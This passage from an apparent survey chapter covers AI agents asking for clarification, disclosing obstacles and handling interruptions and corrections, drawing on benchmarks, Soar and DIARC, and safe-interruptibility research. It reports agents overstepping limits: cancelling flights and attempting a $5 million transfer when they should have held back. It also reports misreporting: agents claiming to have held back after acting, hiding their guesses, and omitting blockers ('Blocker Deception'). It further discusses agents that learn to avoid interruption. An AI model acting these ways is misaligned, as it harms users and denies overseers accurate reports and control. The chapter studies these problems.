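Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The researchers gave the models each question in two ways. In one test they asked for an answer, and another model checked whether the response contained a clarification request. In the other they asked whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the models:

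| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

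Most models could identify most of the ambiguous questions, but they almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

The models recognised ambiguity more often than they asked about it, but the title overstates how well they recognised it. GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. The models also asked rarely partly because the prompt included an instruction to answer. A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so by the value-of-asking rule the model should often answer immediately, preferably noting which version it assumed.

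When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked even less, a side result that may matter more for agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Agents collect documents as they work. If the same thing happens to them, they will ask less the more they have read, even when nothing they read clarifies what the user meant.

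### Knowing when not to act

A wrong guess does more harm when the model can cancel a booking or send money. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents with simulated tools on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. In one task, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file is marked 2024, but the official registry lists 2025.

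When the agent shouldn't act, it passes only if it takes no critical action and either says it is refusing or asks for clarification. It gets credit for the pair only if it passes both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

| Agent | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
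| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

These figures count refusals as well as questions, so they are an upper limit on how often the agents asked. When the agents should have held back, they went ahead in 19.7% of runs. In 17.8% they took no critical action but neither refused nor asked, which leaves the user to work out that something is wrong. In another 2.6% they acted and then told the user that they had held back.

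Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

The value-of-asking rule implies that agents should be more careful when a mistake would be harder to undo. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. The agents held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that called only for a report. In tasks where a problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

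The newest models in this test are a generation old, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Newer models may not do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

### Wrong guesses that look like finished work

A wrong guess is harder to catch when the result looks complete. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) gave five agents data-science tasks. One original task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent, from a table with a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value".

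In 51 tasks of this kind, the agents chose the wrong column in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of cases. Errors were expected because the researchers had made the columns nearly impossible to tell apart, and random guessing would be wrong half the time. The agents' fault was that they rarely disclosed their guesses. None did so in more than 4% of its final answers, although some had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes. When an agent chose the wrong column, the user would have received a working model that predicted the wrong thing.

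The researchers then let each agent put one question to another model that knew the intended column. This helped a great deal:

| Agent | Score on the clear task | Score on the ambiguous task | Score with one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Real colleagues are less available and less reliable than this source of answers, so the gains are probably a best case.

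The agents still had trouble judging when to ask. When instructions encouraged questions, they often asked about clear tasks too. In the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. But when instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and none of the clear ones.

But the same cautious wording failed in another 61 tasks, where the missing information was how the user would score the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about this in 5% of the ambiguous cases and GPT-5.4 in none. A developer therefore can't rely on one wording for every kind of ambiguity.

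Software engineering has the same problem, because bug reports and feature requests often leave out information the programmer needs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built the AmbigSWE benchmark for such underspecified tasks.

### Why models ask so rarely

Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide uncertainty because training rewards responses that people rate as helpful, and a question receives less reward than an answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, which gives a model little guidance about when to ask one. If nearly every training example is a complete request followed by a finished reply, few examples will show a question leading to a better result. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group examined how the commercial models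 were trained, so they remain conjectures about those models.

There is firmer evidence that the usual scores favour agents that don't ask. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a task completion rate of 91.7%, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would prefer Gemini 3 Flash. But it went wrong in more than half of the cases where it should have held back, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

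A training experiment supports the conjecture more directly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) rewarded a small language model only for correct final answers, with a simulated user ready to answer any clarifying question. After training, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous questions. When they also rewarded it for asking at the right time, it did so on 76.3%. So a model rewarded only for correct answers can end up rarely asking, even when asking would help. One likely reason is that this model never asked when training began, so there were few clarifying questions to reinforce.

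Lack of ability is probably part of the explanation too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones even when Su and Cardie gave them only that task.

### Rewarding a question for what the reply adds

Li and colleagues call their full method CIGAsk. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. At each turn the model can think, ask or answer. If it asks, GPT-4o plays the user and replies, knowing which year the user has in mind. The model can earn three rewards:

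1. **For a correct answer.** The reward is higher the more the final answer overlaps with the right one.
2. **For a useful question.** A frozen copy of the model, which the training leaves unchanged, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with reply) − ln P(right answer, without reply)], within set limits.
3. **For good timing.** The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one, and gets nothing for answering a clear question directly.

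Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct 2019 figure a probability of 0.2. The model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "2019", and the probability rises to 0.8. The question's score is 0.3 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.42. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays near 0.2 and the score is almost zero.

The copy has to stay frozen. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions as it changed, it ended up asking about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. They also removed each of the extra rewards in turn:

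| Rewards besides the one for a correct answer | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Useful question | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Good timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

CIGAsk causes more needless questions than the 26% suggests, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In every thousand questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions would be needless. The reward for useful clarifying questions probably contributes to this, since a reply can make the right answer more probable even when the original question was clear.

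On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, the model asked 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But the 9.4% is for Natural Questions, and Su and Cardie cite earlier research that found more than half of that set underspecified, so the model may well ask too little there.

### A separate model that asks the questions

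Deng and colleagues leave the agent as it is and train a second, much smaller model, called a clarifier, to work beside it. The agent handles simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. After each use of a tool, the clarifier either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward depends on how probable it finds the user's true goal, which the researchers know:

reward = average ln P(goal, after the exchange) − average ln P(goal, before it)

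The log-probability is averaged over the tokens, or pieces of words, in a written statement of the goal. If the average rises from −1.20 to −1.05, the reward is 0.15, meaning a typical token has become about 16% more probable. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing, and it can be negative if an irrelevant exchange distracts the model and makes the goal less probable.

Deng and colleagues had the simulated user give information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the whole goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would have learned to ask that every time.

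Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and reduced one agent's success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the rate to 17.8%. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The first agent succeeded only 18% of the time even with complete instructions at the start, so the trained clarifier provided nearly all the benefit of complete instructions, and most of the agent's failures had causes other than missing information.

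The researchers also tried replacing their reward with another model's rating of each question. With that clarifier, success on airline tasks was 8%, compared with 14.3% without a clarifier. A well-worded question can still fail to elicit useful information, which is a good reason to score the reply.

The drop from 4.2 questions to 1.3 suggests that the clarifier asks fewer needless questions, although the totals don't show which ones were necessary. The reward also doesn't account for the user's time, so c is zero in the value-of-asking rule, and any question that makes the goal even slightly more probable is better than not asking. Deng and colleagues say a practical system should weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user.

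Both methods require access to the right answer or the true goal during training, and both rely on a cooperative simulated user. They may work less well with people who reply "whatever you think" or who haven't yet decided what they want.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers chose or altered, so they can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

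People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Experienced users also let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to stop checking every action and instead step in when something looks wrong.

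Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions presumably answered questions Claude should have asked.

The figures are encouraging, but they don't contradict the benchmarks, because nobody knows how many of these tasks were ambiguous or what share of those led to a question. Anthropic interprets the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But an agent that asked at a constant rate per step would also ask more often on complex tasks, because they take more steps. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning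 mode may affect the results. Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the sessions.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user afterwards what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models the company released in November 2026 failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduce the omissions. However, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

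A user who wants to correct an agent is worse off when it doesn't report an obstacle than when it doesn't ask a question. Suppose an agent has to update a report using this month's sales file, can't find the file, and uses last month's without saying so. The user doesn't know there was a decision to make, so they have no reason to look for a mistake.

A Soar agent that couldn't open this month's file would reach an impasse, so it couldn't carry on as though the file had opened. When a language model's tool returns "file not found", the message is added to the other text in the model's context, and the model may ignore it.

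But an impasse doesn't guarantee that the agent will tell the teacher about the problem. A Soar agent might have a rule to use the latest available file, and it would then resolve the impasse without telling the teacher. Rosie handled a missing soda in much the same way, by going to find one without asking. That was helpful, but choosing a sales file without asking would be less helpful.

Developers can add a safeguard to the software around a language model, much as KnowNo puts a statistical check around its planner. For example, the software could list failed tool calls and not mark a task as finished until the agent's report accounts for each one. This would catch missing files and broken tools, but these are among the problems that agents already handle best. Liu and colleagues found that agents got both tasks right in 61% of pairs involving missing or failing tools, but in only 28% of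 those with conflicting evidence. The software would not detect a conflict such as the file being marked 2024 while the registry lists 2025, because neither tool failed.

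## Stopping and redirecting an agent during a task

To correct a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed, a teacher has to give an instruction the agent didn't ask for. Instructo-Soar didn't allow this, because such an instruction could invalidate reasoning the agent hadn't finished.

In one of Huffman and Laird's sample lessons, a teacher tells the agent never to grasp red blocks because they are explosive. Suppose the agent received this instruction while imagining a run in which it picked up a red block. The run would then combine steps that assume grasping the block is fine with steps that assume it is not. If the agent continued, chunking could turn this inconsistent reasoning into a permanent rule. To prevent that, the agent would have to find and rework every conclusion that depended on the old belief. The problem is smaller for an agent that has paused to ask a question, because it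 expects new knowledge at that point.

A robot that has already started moving faces another difficulty, since it may have to undo some of what it has done.

### IMPROV and the command "Stop!"

In *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, Laird, Pearson and Huffman (1996) combine Instructo-Soar with IMPROV, a Soar program that repairs false knowledge after a failure. The combined agent lets the teacher interrupt. In their example, it starts with the false belief from the lesson about the light, that pushing any button on the table will turn the light on. The table holds a red button, which works, and a green one, which doesn't. The researchers call the original Instructo-Soar "paranoid" because it asks for approval of such guesses. The combined agent doesn't ask and relies on discovering its mistakes later.

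When someone asks for the light, the agent may therefore push the green button. It recovers in three stages, and the teacher can help with each:

1. **Detecting the error.** The light stays off and no rule proposes another action, so the agent recognises that it is making no progress. The teacher can get in earlier by saying "Stop!" while the agent's hand is still moving over the green button. The agent then behaves as if the push had already failed. It stores "push the green button" in this situation as a negative example.
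2. **Finding a plan that works.** The agent tries other plans one after another, starting with those that past cases suggest are most likely to succeed. If the teacher says "Push the red button", it tries that next. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the agent goes back to searching.
3. **Finding the cause.** The agent compares the plan that worked with the one that failed and guesses which feature made the difference. The red button differs from the green one in colour, but also in position. "Think about color" steers the agent to the right feature.

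The researchers wanted to show that the combination was feasible, so they gave the joined agent only enough knowledge for simple examples like this one, and there are no success rates. Learning from failure does little harm when the worst outcome is a dark room, but an agent that deletes files would need Instructo-Soar's question restored.

The weak point is that the agent takes "Stop!" to mean that the chosen action will not achieve the goal, and it keeps the goal. It also assumes that some plan will succeed, so it never has to decide when to give up. For example, the agent may be reaching for a red button to turn on a light when the teacher says "Stop!" because a baby is asleep in the room. The agent then wrongly records that the red button doesn't work and reaches for the green one to turn on the light.

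### Four meanings of "stop"

A teacher who says "stop" to an agent that is turning on a light could mean at least four things:

| Meaning | Possible reason | What the agent should do after halting | What it should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong means | "That's the wrong button" | Try another way to turn on the light | This button doesn't work the light |
| Wrong goal | "I wanted the fan" | Drop the goal and take the new one | It misunderstood the request |
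| Not now | "The baby is asleep" | Keep the goal and wait | Nothing about the button |
| Hand back control | "Let me do it" | Do nothing until told | Nothing about the button |

The agent has to halt in all four cases, so it can halt at once without knowing the teacher's reason and work out the rest afterwards. It sometimes has to halt carefully. For example, a robot holding a full pan shouldn't let go of it.

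If the teacher gives a stop command and says nothing more, the safest assumption is that they want control back. If they meant "wrong button" instead, they need only one more sentence to correct the agent's mistake. The opposite mistake is worse, because the agent reaches for another button while the teacher believes it has stopped. IMPROV's interpretation made sense in a program for repairing errors, but it is a poor default for a stop command.

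Later systems interpret interruptions differently. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 80,000 simulated navigation episodes in which an interruption means something close to "not now". When a more urgent errand arrives, the agent finishes its current errand, does the urgent one, and then resumes its original list from its new location. The benchmark repeats the next instruction when the agent resumes the list, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have remembered it. Finishing the current errand first is reasonable if the new request is to organise the cabinets, but it would be useless as a response to "stop".

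### How DIARC corrects an instruction

Often the teacher also says what they want instead. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, gave DIARC, the robot architecture from Tufts, a procedure for corrections such as "Actually, go to the Alpha desk". They distinguish these from plain cancellations such as "stop", which offer no replacement. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Detect the correction.** DIARC looks for one of 11 editing terms, such as "actually", "no", "sorry", "wait" or "I mean", at the start or end of a sentence. It also checks that the sentence resembles the speaker's previous one in structure. This rules out "Wait for me to give you the block", which contains an editing term but corrects nothing.
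2. **Halt.** The robot stops its current action as quickly as is safe.
3. **Merge the correction with the earlier instruction.** If the teacher said "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then "Actually, use the Beta desk", the second sentence doesn't mention the block. DIARC labels "the Beta desk" as a location, finds the location in the first sentence, and swaps the two. The result is "Retrieve the block from the Beta desk".
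4. **Find conflicts.** DIARC keeps a list of facts about the world, such as "the soda is on the plate", and compares it with the new goal.
5. **Undo them.** It turns each conflicting fact into its opposite, such as "the soda is not on the plate", and has a planner work out how to make that true.
6. **Replan.** From this cleaned-up state, the planner finds a way to reach the new goal.

The researchers demonstrated the last three steps on a robot arm that assembled meals. In one run, an operator ordered meal two, which consists of peanut butter, orange juice and grapes. The robot had begun with the peanut butter when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. Both versions of the meal include peanut butter, so the robot had nothing to undo and only changed the rest of its plan.

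In another run, the operator ordered meal three, which has soda, fries and chicken. Once the soda was on the plate, the operator said "Deliver a meal number one instead", which has peaches, cereal and milk. The robot took the soda off and then assembled meal one. An agent that only replaced its goal might have left the soda on the plate and delivered it with meal one.

DIARC counts a fact as a conflict if it is irrelevant to the new goal. Taken literally, this rule would also make the robot remove a napkin that somebody else had put on the plate. It would be safer to undo only what the robot had done since the original instruction, but that isn't always possible. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't unbreak something or take back a message it has sent, and they limit their claim to tasks like moving and assembling things, which are usually easy to reverse.

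Merging can go wrong too. If a teacher says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot has to change its movement as well as its tool. The correction doesn't mention the movement, so replacing "hammer" with "screwdriver" in the original instruction isn't enough.

To test whether people interpret corrections as DIARC does, the researchers showed 30 people pictures with written instructions and asked them to click where the instructions led. Their answers matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. At least seven of the 36 questions contained no correction, which probably raised the overall figure. Agreement was 95% for choosing blocks, 99% for choosing tools, and 97% for moves to a named place.

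Agreement fell to 79% for relative movements, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". DIARC undoes the first move and then goes up, so it finishes above its starting point. A person who moves up from where the first command led would finish back at the start. The researchers couldn't explain the disagreements, because they were few and followed no clear pattern. If a robot is near a table edge, it would be worth asking the teacher which position they meant.

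### Interruptions that a learning agent should ignore

IMPROV learns from every "Stop!", but sometimes an agent should not learn from an interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. If a trip outside takes as long as a round of sorting, the average reward for a trip is 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it kept fetching boxes in dry weather.

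Their solution begins by treating the interruption as an action forced on the robot. If the robot instead experienced it as something that happens when it tries to carry a box, it would learn that carrying boxes often fails. Whether the bias disappears then depends on the learning rule. Two common rules both estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

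Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes there, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Let γ be 1 and ignore later rounds. Q-learning always uses the value of the best available action, which is carrying a box, so it values going outside at 1. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles around 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it still learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted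 it again. They also showed how to repair Sarsa by changing its update so that, when a person interrupts, it replaces the forced action with one the robot's own policy would have chosen.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always stop it at the same place. It must therefore sometimes ignore the button, though less and less often. Under one of the proof's schedules, with the constant set to 1, a robot that had been in a situation 100 times would ignore one in ten presses there, and after 10,000 times, one in a hundred. A smaller constant would make the button more reliable but slow the exploration. Few people would want a stop button that works 90% of the time, so a designer might reasonably give up the guarantee of perfect learning instead.

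A safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from interruptions, which is right in the rain example, but in the green button example the interruption should teach it something. A teacher therefore needs two separate signals, one that stops the agent without affecting what it learns and one that marks the action as a mistake. Nicolescu's robot needed the same separation for a different reason. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown. The agent should prepare for these by putting down what it is carrying, but it shouldn't resist them.

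They also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, one such method, among those that are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple change can sometimes fix them. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. A user who interrupts such an agent doesn't change its weights, so a bias could arise only if the developer later trained on interrupted sessions and gave them lower rewards than finished ones. The agent might then learn to act in ways that prompt fewer interruptions, perhaps by reporting less about what it is doing. It would have picked up this habit in training, not by reasoning that it should avoid shutdown.

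### Talking to a robot while it works

Robots run by foundation models often have two parts. A high-level model looks at the scene and issues short commands in words, and a low-level model turns each command into movements. This gives a person a natural place to step in. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets users say "stop" and then give a correction such as "move a bit to the left". The correction temporarily replaces the high-level model's command and goes straight to the low-level model. "Stop" on its own makes the robot pause, and the correction then conveys what the user wants, which avoids IMPROV's mistake.

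The researchers tested spoken corrections on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task. Without help, the robot got one item into a small plastic bag in 65% of trials, two items in 20%, and all three in none. Spoken corrections raised the success rates at these stages by 25 to 50 percentage points. The gains were 30 to 45 points for preparing trail mix and 15 to 25 for cleaning a plate. The researchers then trained the high-level model on the recorded corrections, and the robot kept much of the improvement when it worked alone.

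Corrections can't help if the low-level model can't carry them out. Shi and colleagues found that their robot was far from perfect even with a person directing it. A correction such as "move a bit to the left" works best when the robot has the right goal and only its movement is off. "That's not trash" requires the robot to work out what the speaker is objecting to.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a high-level model that can take users' remarks into account during a task. The model reconsiders its command every second, and immediately when someone speaks. If a user says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the robot puts down the bowl it is holding. After saying "leave it alone", the user can signal when the robot may continue. A version of the robot without the high-level model did not respond to live remarks. Across three kinds of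 task, the high-level model's commands matched what the user wanted over 40% more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was still full. Today's general models are much stronger, so the gap may have shrunk.

Some systems must finish a step before they take in a new instruction. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by running two copies of the model, one to control the robot and the other to listen. If the listening copy detects "Stop!", it produces a special marker that halts the other copy and the robot. The researchers trained it to do this by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recordings of ordinary tasks. They report a very high success rate for emergency stops on a real humanoid robot. But this stop works only if a neural network recognizes the command, so a robot that can hurt someone also needs a button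 that doesn't depend on the model.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) identifies failures that people catch but models miss when they watch a robot and issue corrections in a person's place. If a faulty depth reading makes the gripper release an object too far above a shelf, a person sees the gap at once, but it is hard to detect from camera images. People also know things that the images don't show, such as the need to close the gripper slowly so that a baseball doesn't slip.

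### Changing the request halfway

A robot that stops reliably may still be unable to start on the new task. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, gave simulated robots a new instruction at different points in a task and measured how often they dealt properly with the old task and completed the new one:

| Robot model | No change | Change before touching an object | Change while holding it | Change after the action |
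|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

The first two are ordinary models, which learn from demonstrations that each show one task from beginning to end. None of these demonstrations shows a robot starting to fetch a lemon while already holding a box of cookies. SwitchVLA learns to move backwards through a demonstration when the instruction no longer fits and the robot is touching something, so it puts the cookies back first. This requires no extra demonstrations, but SwitchVLA still failed in about half the cases where the robot was holding an object.

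In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) get better results with a simpler method they call "undo before redo". When the user changes the request, the robot opens its gripper, plays its past movements backwards, and starts the new task from a familiar position. In simulation, the user changed the task after the robot had carried out three short batches of movements. Undoing those movements raised the success rate from 7% to 91% with one robot model and from 20% to 100% with another, without further training. The tests differ from Li and colleagues', so the figures aren't directly comparable.

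RoboThink's method resembles DIARC's undo step, but it reverses movements rather than facts about the world. Reversing movements requires no list of facts and no planner, so it suits a neural network that has neither. However, it can leave the world in the wrong state. A robot that opens its gripper before backing up will drop the glass it was holding, whereas DIARC's planner would search for a way to put the glass down. RoboThink's method seems best suited to corrections that come before the robot has moved anything important.

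Software agents have to cope with changed requests too. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six language models during 165 web tasks, usually 60% of the way through. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request, or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption.

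These scores are weaker evidence about interruption than they seem. The researchers compared each interrupted agent with one that never received the new information, not with one that had the full request from the start, so some of the failures were probably on tasks the model couldn't have done even without an interruption. Claude Opus 4.5 has also had several successors. The benchmark's interruptions never invalidate work the agent has already done, so they don't test whether an agent that has ordered the wrong item would cancel the order before placing a new one.

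## Changing a task that has already been learned

A teacher who redirects an agent in the middle of a task corrects only that run. Unless the learned task changes too, the agent will make the same mistake next time. An override is an instruction that takes precedence over a learned task from then on. Designers have built overrides either by leaving the old knowledge in memory and adding something that prevails over it when the agent decides what to do, or by editing the stored task.

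### Adding a rule that outvotes the old one

Soar had to use the first way. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, explains that chunking never modifies an existing rule. His abstract for a talk that January, published in AIList Digest (*AIList V6 #4*, 1988), adds that Soar never forgets or replaces rules, and that neither its learning mechanism nor its problem solving can inspect them. If chunking turns a bad guess into a rule, that rule is permanent. Laird's solution was to leave the rule in place and correct the decision. The agent deliberately reconsiders choices that might be wrong, and chunking turns the better choice into a new rule.

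Laird, Yager and colleagues, in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, applied this to a real robot arm. Their system, Robo-Soar, had to line up small blocks while a camera looked down from above. With a person's advice it learned to pick up cubes, and one of its new rules was roughly this:

*If the gripper is empty and above a block that has to be moved, then approaching the block is the best choice.*

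The researchers then gave the arm triangular prisms. Two sides of a prism slope, so the gripper has to close on the vertical faces. In the camera's view from above, a prism looks like a cube with a line down the middle. The old rule doesn't take the line into account, so the gripper may come down at the wrong angle, close on the sloping sides and rise without the block.

Robo-Soar can see afterwards that the block is still on the table, but this isn't enough to put it right. Its internal simulation of picking up a block was designed for cubes. If someone just tells it to open the gripper, it predicts that approaching again will work, and it will repeat the failure indefinitely. The recovery method therefore makes it distrust its own knowledge for a while:

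1. **Force an impasse.** Robo-Soar adds a dummy operator with contradictory preferences, which make it both better and worse than every real option. This guarantees an impasse at every decision, so the teacher can step in.
2. **Mark the old choice as wrong.** Pointing to the right action would not be enough, because the old rule would still make approaching "best". The teacher has Robo-Soar examine the line on the block and the angle of the gripper, and then marks approaching as a failure.
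3. **Mark the new choice as right.** The teacher does the same for rotating the gripper and marks it as a success.
4. **Return to normal.** The teacher signals that the problem is fixed, and Robo-Soar drops the dummy operator.

Chunking compiles the second step into a correcting rule:

*If the gripper is above a block, its angle differs from the line on the block, and it can rotate, then rotating is better than approaching.*

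When the gripper is misaligned over a prism, both the old rule and the correcting rule match. Soar gives a direct comparison between two operators priority over a general "best" preference, so the gripper rotates. Once it is aligned, the correcting rule no longer matches, and the old rule lowers the gripper.

With IMPROV, nobody has to find the faulty rule, because the agent only has to identify which decision went wrong. Laird and colleagues count this as a great simplification in their 1996 paper on IMPROV. They also argue that letting an agent examine and modify all its knowledge at will comes to require a lot of computation as that knowledge grows.

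The correcting rule changes what Robo-Soar does, but Robo-Soar's simulation still predicts that a misaligned gripper will lift a prism. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, Hucka and colleagues, 1990) presents a general technique for using a person's guidance to correct and extend the agent's domain knowledge, again by chunking alone, and demonstrates it with real blocks and the same type of arm.

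### When the old rule acts again

The features that the teacher points out become the conditions of the correcting rule, so they determine when the correction applies. If the teacher marked approaching as bad without pointing out any features, Robo-Soar would avoid approaching any block. If the teacher points out too many features, the correction applies in too few situations.

Robo-Soar's camera could also read a number on each block. Suppose the first prism is block 3, and the teacher has the agent examine the number along with the line and the angle. The correcting rule now applies only to block 3:

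| Block under the gripper | Old rule prefers | Correcting rule prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, a cube | Approaching | Does not match | The arm picks it up |
| Block 3, a prism, misaligned | Approaching | Rotating | The arm rotates, then picks it up |
| Block 4, a prism, misaligned | Approaching | Does not match | The arm comes down and fails, as it did before the lesson |

The teacher has watched the correction work on block 3 and has no reason to expect trouble with block 4. Even the rule that Robo-Soar actually learned has a similar gap. If glare hides the line from the camera, the correcting rule doesn't match, so the old rule applies.

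If a robot drops a block, the teacher loses a few seconds and can give another lesson. But if the old rule made the robot hand over knives blade first, the teacher would want to know every situation in which the robot could still follow that rule. Testing can't show this, because each successful test covers only one situation.

### Editing the steps of a script

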